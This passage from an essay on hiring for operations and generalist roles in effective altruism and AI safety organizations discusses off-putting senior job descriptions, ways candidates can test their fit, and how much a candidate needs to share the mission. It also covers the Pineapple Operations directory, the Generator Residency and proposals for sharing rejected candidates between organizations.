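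### How senior jobs put candidates off

Some of the same faults are visible before anyone is hired. An anonymous manager with about nine years' experience, who had run teams of more than 20 people, wrote on the EA Forum about being approached many times in a few months for jobs such as chief operating officer, chief of staff or head of special projects. The manager didn't apply for many of these jobs because they looked unappealing.

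In some job descriptions, more than half the work was setting up processes, which the manager considered only one of about eight skills a senior operator should have. The others included setting strategy, leading people through uncertainty and persuading colleagues to drop their favorite projects. Some descriptions said the job would free existing leaders to do strategic work, which the manager took to mean doing whatever those leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that the new hire, not being technical, would stay out of the biggest strategic decisions. Agarwalla later made a similar complaint about founders who can't share control.

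A person involved in hiring for senior operations roles disagreed with much of this. They had never seen an EA organization do it so blatantly, but could easily believe it happened. They also thought some candidates were unreasonably opposed to repetitive work. They had themselves spoken to about 60 applicants for a training programme, work that was repetitive but seemed crucial. Hiring someone who refuses such work is very damaging, so employers may deliberately promise less influence and more drudgery than the job will involve. The anonymous manager accepted that every job has some dull work, but replied that good candidates will still infer from a description consisting mostly of dull work that the employer won't know how to use them.

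Both can be right, since a warning that protects an employer from one bad hire may also drive away several good candidates. The anonymous manager had only heard secondhand that these jobs attracted few great applicants, and someone at Rethink Priorities said its hiring for senior operations had mostly gone more smoothly than expected. But the complaints closely match those from the brainstorm, where people already in operations jobs described mundane tasks and too little say in strategy, so a candidate who turns down such a job may have judged it correctly.

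The same task can also mean different things in different jobs. One commenter had heard of a senior person who didn't apply for operations jobs because they involved managing the chief executive's inbox. In its 2026 review of senior roles in AI safety, 80,000 Hours says a chief of staff may take over the leader's inbox. But the chief of staff it describes also sits in on most of the leader's meetings and decisions, and aims to eventually run whole projects with little supervision.

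## How can people who are not researchers get these jobs, and what should employers and advisers change?

Candidates can learn a lot about the work before taking an operations job. Agarwalla wrote, in a reply to the brainstorm notes that Agarwalla and Dawn published, that Pineapple Operations created its guides to give candidates a more realistic picture of these jobs. Agarwalla hoped employers would read them too.

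### Testing fit before committing

Pineapple Operations describes a good candidate as someone who likes helping other people do their best work and who sees tasks through, even if that means chasing colleagues. They must switch between tasks all day and meet fixed deadlines, such as those for legal paperwork. They need attention to detail but not perfectionism, because a version that is 80% as good for 20% of the effort is often enough. Good candidates also learn fast and notice when several similar requests call for one new process. Eli Nathan, a former operations assistant at Open Philanthropy, warned people who loved university that several operations staff had told Nathan they missed academia or research.

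Agarwalla's move from operations to product management shows why reading a list of traits isn't enough to tell whether operations work suits someone. Agarwalla had assumed that being good at getting things done made someone an operations person. Agarwalla realized only after learning the job that the real motivation had been a feeling of "if not me, then who?", which didn't make repetitive tasks any more interesting.

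A full-time job is a large commitment to make as a test, though, and the guide suggests several smaller ones. People can run events for a student group, do administration for a local charity, or help a friend with a visa application. Organizing a local EA group is good practice for events and budgets, but it usually involves more relationship-building and discussion of ideas than back-office work. People can also learn from applying for jobs, since candidates who get far enough can try a work test and ask the employer questions.

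Small, fast-growing companies outside EA are another option. Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who later worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, emailed about 15 technology startups in Cambridge, England, asking for administrative work. One replied and offered a two-month internship, which became a permanent job. As the company grew from 10 people to about 40 over the next two years, Sidhu-Brar took on human resources, accounting, compliance and recruitment, and eventually managed a small team. Sidhu-Brar wasn't sure whether this approach usually works or whether it was just luck. According to the guide, small companies may offer little training and are more likely to be badly managed.

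While at that company, Sidhu-Brar also did two part-time projects in EA. One came from a founder who needed bookkeeping help and heard about Sidhu-Brar from someone who remembered them from a retreat. Sidhu-Brar got the other by asking an organization's leader at a conference. Employers rarely advertise such work, so the guide recommends asking around, though it acknowledges Sawyer Bernath's argument that EA relies too much on personal connections. That hadn't changed much by 2026. Nearly all the employers interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* indicated that they mostly hired through people they knew.

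Candidates without connections can now try to get noticed by doing small projects on their own. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists problems that people in the field have noticed but are too busy to fix, and encourages readers to start without waiting for a job or permission. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it is harder for people who can't afford to work for free, and an employer may not value the result. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, a professional with ten years of experience in product work described being told to show initiative by building something, though nobody could say what kind of project would count.

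The guide's pay information is now mostly out of date. In 2022 it listed advertised salaries of £35,000 to £75,000, and sometimes more, for British operations jobs. In 2026 Kairos advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kairos had just received $50 million, so smaller employers may pay much less.

### How much does a candidate need to share the mission?

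The guide says that candidates for early-stage or small EA organizations need to be involved in EA or share the organization's aims. It argues that a small team works better when everyone agrees on its direction, and that people from EA are more likely to recover from setbacks and stay. This matters less at larger organizations, particularly for specialists such as nonprofit accountants, who may be hard to find within EA. Agarwalla and Malikova knew of a handful of operations staff who had started with little background in EA.

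A commenter on the brainstorm notes thought that employers' unwillingness to hire outside EA was a bottleneck. This commenter had seen outsiders do well if their personality suited the team, and thought that a typical member of EA would rather work on the big picture than carry out plans. By contrast, 80,000 Hours, also offering only its own impressions, had reported in 2018 that hiring people with little interest in EA usually went badly.

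In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation divided the jobs by type of work rather than by employer size. For "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, they thought an experienced professional who knew little about AI safety would usually be good enough. "Soft ops", such as managing programmes or recruiting talent, requires someone who knows the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

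This is a more useful distinction than size, but it is hard to apply at a five-person organization where the same employee handles payroll and plans a fellowship. The organization can pay an outside accountant for a few hours a month and hire someone who knows AI safety for the rest. If it can't divide the work, it has to decide which half would be harder for a new employee to learn.

A commenter who had run a small AI safety group argued that someone hired without understanding the field's strategy would have a severely limited chance of promotion, which could create "weird dynamics". This might be fine for an accountant who is happy to remain an accountant. The commenter also worried that another AI safety organization might later hire the same person for a job they would do badly. The concern about promotion seems stronger, since the other organization could do its own checks.

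Even when shared aims matter, employers may test for familiarity with the community instead. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the hiring side described questions on values that depended on such things as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right vocabulary. A committed civil servant could do worse on these questions than someone who has spent a summer in Berkeley but doesn't care much about the mission. Employers could test for shared aims more directly by giving candidates a decision in which the mission makes a difference, such as whether to spend a grant quickly or save it, and asking them to explain their choice.

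Employers also make assumptions about whole professions. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although the commenter's own work had often involved new problems, little information and few resources. But Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the AI safety community, according to the announcement of a 2026 panel called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Chai had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's public service.

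The experienced professionals interviewed wanted employers to change other parts of the hiring process. Five described advertisements that seemed to combine all of an organization's unsolved problems into one job, and four said job titles or terms didn't match those in other industries. Seven wanted more feedback after a rejection. Writing to hundreds of people individually would take too long, but one organization had tried sending general feedback to everyone it rejected at the same stage.

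Another suggestion, from a professional who had been through hiring at large technology companies, is to make an offer to the first candidate who meets all the requirements, as the best employers there did. That would shorten searches that can last for months. It works only if the employer has decided what the requirements are, so an organization with a vague advertisement would have to settle them first.

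### Why applicants crowd into the same jobs

A fairer hiring process does not help fill useful jobs that hardly anyone considers. In 2022 Agarwalla argued that people in EA neglect many such jobs because of availability bias, the tendency to rely on examples that come to mind easily. Agarwalla called the few careers and roles that get most of EA's attention "highlighted paths". 80,000 Hours recommends quite a broad range of careers, but Agarwalla thought that people fixated on particular jobs within that range, often at EA organizations. These jobs are few, very competitive and tied to certain places.

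Agarwalla's argument has five steps:

1. EA raises people's standards for what counts as an effective job. Few jobs clearly meet the new standard, and people may feel that any other job needs the community's approval.
2. The jobs that do meet it offer status, a sense of meaning and colleagues with similar values, as well as the feeling of having nearly as much impact as possible.
3. Job boards, careers fairs and friends keep bringing up the same openings. This makes the jobs easy to find and apply for, but no easier to get.
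4. Other paths now take more work than they did before the person discovered EA. An ordinary career no longer seems good enough, so the person has to research alternatives and find contacts alone.
5. Highlighted paths attract far more people than they can absorb, while useful work elsewhere goes undone.

Agarwalla supported this by observing that some EA jobs are notoriously hard to get, and illustrated it with a diagram that wasn't based on data. Large numbers of applicants are consistent with the argument, but these jobs would also attract many applicants if they were simply the best ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these jobs with equally valuable ones that get less publicity.

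Agarwalla pointed out that 80,000 Hours' 2018 campaign had encouraged many people to try operations, and took this as a sign that advisers can make a neglected path respectable. But by 2020, 80,000 Hours reported that the remaining openings had become more competitive. If advisers promote a path without checking how many jobs it has, they may just create another crowded one.

Agarwalla tentatively proposed several remedies. The most relevant to employers is targeted outreach, which means bringing a specific opening to the people most likely to suit it. A recruiting agency could do this through headhunting, personal recommendations or advertisements on specialist job boards. Agarwalla also wanted the movement to predict which skills it would need and start preparing people one to three years ahead, instead of reacting to shortages. This could help with chiefs of staff, who take years to train,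 but AI safety changes so fast that the predictions could easily be wrong.

For job hunters, Agarwalla suggested coaching on whatever was holding each person back, and workshops where people would send networking emails and finish applications together. Job boards could list more openings outside EA and make the ones suitable for new graduates easier to find. Agarwalla also wanted advisers to tell people plainly that they would have to look for opportunities themselves.

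One commenter agreed that most people who can create their own path would do more good that way, but called this "a really high bar". Many people lack the temperament, skills or knowledge for it, and the commenter expected that most of them always would, so encouraging everyone to be independent could do more harm than good. The commenter preferred creating more jobs and programmes for people who weren't ready to work independently, and gave the example of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities.

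This objection is strong against the advice to be proactive but much weaker against targeted outreach, which requires less of the candidate. A finance manager who would never create their own job might happily apply for one if a recruiter called. Agarwalla also proposed more support for people on less familiar paths, so the two sides differ mainly over how many people could use that support.

In September 2023 Agarwalla returned to the subject in *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and in EA it has led many people to work on AI safety. Agarwalla sympathized with this view but worried that people were choosing these careers for the wrong reasons.

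One reason was money. Agarwalla wrote that the jobs paid very well for nonprofit work, with early-career salaries sometimes within 30% of those at companies. Because only a handful of funders supported the work, people had an incentive to agree with them, and applicants might propose projects the funders would like over ones that would do more good. EA's most influential organizations also gave AI safety careers the highest status, and people in those careers could meet important funders and thinkers or get into exclusive shared offices.

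Training had a similar effect. Since about 2020, EA organizations had set up many more courses and fellowships for longtermist careers than for others. Agarwalla noticed that people preferred these to good alternatives elsewhere, such as a master's degree in machine learning, a research assistant job or applied machine learning work at a company. Mentors in AI safety were still hard to find, so someone who chose a course with a familiar name might get less guidance than at a university.

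These are Agarwalla's observations from conversations, and they mostly concern people training for research. Generalists had few EA courses to choose from in 2023, but the point about pay and status applies to them too. A commenter added, and Agarwalla agreed, that people also had incentives to work for a grantmaker instead of an organization that depends on grants, and for a company building advanced AI instead of a group outside it.

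### What Pineapple Operations achieved

Pineapple Operations tried to match people with jobs. It began as a free service that helped people doing longtermist work find personal and executive assistants, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Pineapple Operations* (2023). Holly Morgan founded it. *Update on Pineapple Operations* credits a team that included Ronja Krischke, Jennifer Waldmann, Laura Pomarius and Alimi Salifou for working with her on the early version.

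Agarwalla and Malikova took over the Pineapple Operations directory and, in October 2022, opened it to everyone looking for operations work. It had more than 100 candidates by then, and the team removed only spam. They thought that checking candidates or offering personal help could be very valuable, but they didn't have time to do either.

By January 2023 the directory had more than 180 candidates and had added marketing, communications and fundraising, which small organizations often treat as operations. Agarwalla and Malikova knew of at least nine people who had found jobs through it in three months, mostly part-time. At least four others had strong leads or were at a late stage of an application. The pair had enough money to run the directory for roughly six months and were looking for about $10,000 for collaborations and small experiments.

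They first estimated the cost at about $420 per placement, then doubled it to $850 to allow for the part-time jobs. Neither figure included Agarwalla's unpaid work, and some of the nine might have found the same jobs anyway. Someone at Epoch, an AI research group, compared the original estimate with the roughly $8,000 Epoch spent evaluating candidates for each hire. But employers using Pineapple still had to evaluate candidates themselves, so the directory could replace only part of that cost.

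One employer needed an assistant who knew the EA community, found several promising people in the directory, and sent them a short trial task. The employer then gave one person a paid work trial and hired them. The process took much less time than an open hiring round. Of the nine people placed, five had spent more than 100 hours on EA and only one had spent fewer than 20, so Pineapple may have been better at helping employers find people in or near the movement than at bringing in outsiders.

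It is unclear whether the directory is still active. Earlier in 2026, Agarwalla described it on the EA Forum as a current project, but has since replaced that description with "Currently exploring new projects" and no longer mentions Pineapple. Malikova refers to working there in the past tense.

### Training generalists and sharing candidates

The Generator Residency gives people a chance to prove themselves before an employer takes a risk on them. Kairos and Constellation ran it for the first time from June to August 2026. Residents got $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and pitching projects, then carried them out with a budget and advice from experienced staff. Some could continue for another three months.

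Several projects in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* closely resemble the jobs that employers find hard to fill. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organization and mostly worked on recruiting. Eliana Du did a similar job for a team leader at Constellation, helping with everything from email to the search for a chief executive. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and used the interviews to design a workshop series on managing people. If the series works, it could help with the bad management that operations staff complain about.

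Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time ones at impactful organizations within 12 months of the programme ending. That deadline is in August 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the residency has met its target. Even then, a high success rate would be hard to interpret, because people who can win one of 27 places might have found good jobs without the residency.

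The residency is also mainly for junior people, while the most serious shortage seems to be of senior people. Kairos and Constellation argue that motivated juniors can learn quickly, and some may become chiefs of staff within a few years. Lauren Ochotnicka welcomed the residency as a first step but pointed out that people with decades of experience may be unable to move to California for several weeks. Two residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, planned a three-day workshop for such people in September 2026, with follow-up support. In London, a group of early-career generalists has started Gen Stream for people at an earlier career stage than most of Generator's residents.

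These programmes address the commenter's objection to Agarwalla's advice, because they help people who couldn't get into these jobs on their own. But they could become highlighted paths too, with many applicants for each place and employers who treat completing one as a requirement. To avoid that, employers would have to keep considering people who learned the same skills at an ordinary company.

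Employers could also make better use of the candidates they reject. A manager who finds 20 promising candidates for one job turns away 19 whom another organization might want. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek proposed that organizations share the most promising of these candidates, with their consent, through regular exchanges or a common database. Zurek, who was writing mainly about research fellowships, also suggested that someone who narrowly missed a place on one could go straight to an interview for another. When employers reject strong candidates, they could at least tell them that they came close.

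Sharing applicants between organizations is currently slow. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026) describes how a recruiter for a programme called Frame had to ask another organization for its list of applicants, search it by hand and copy suitable applicants into a different system. Those applicants then had to answer many of the same questions again. The recruiter built a prototype of a better tool in a weekend.

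Kairos is already testing one, called Talent Commons, with several organizations. Hiring managers can search for people who have applied for jobs or taken part in programmes, and see information those organizations have contributed. Candidates can see everything in their own profiles, add to it or leave the system. Pineapple's directory was open to anyone but gave employers little information about how good a candidate was. Talent Commons is less open, so an experienced outsider who has never applied for a job or programme at one of the participating organizations won't be in it unless its organizers find another way to add people.

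It could also spread mistakes. If one interviewer wrongly records a low opinion of a candidate, other employers may never give that person a chance. Applicants may also hesitate to refuse consent if they think refusing will hurt their prospects. Sharing only positive recommendations, as Zurek's proposal implies, would avoid much of the first problem, though employers might still wonder why someone had none.
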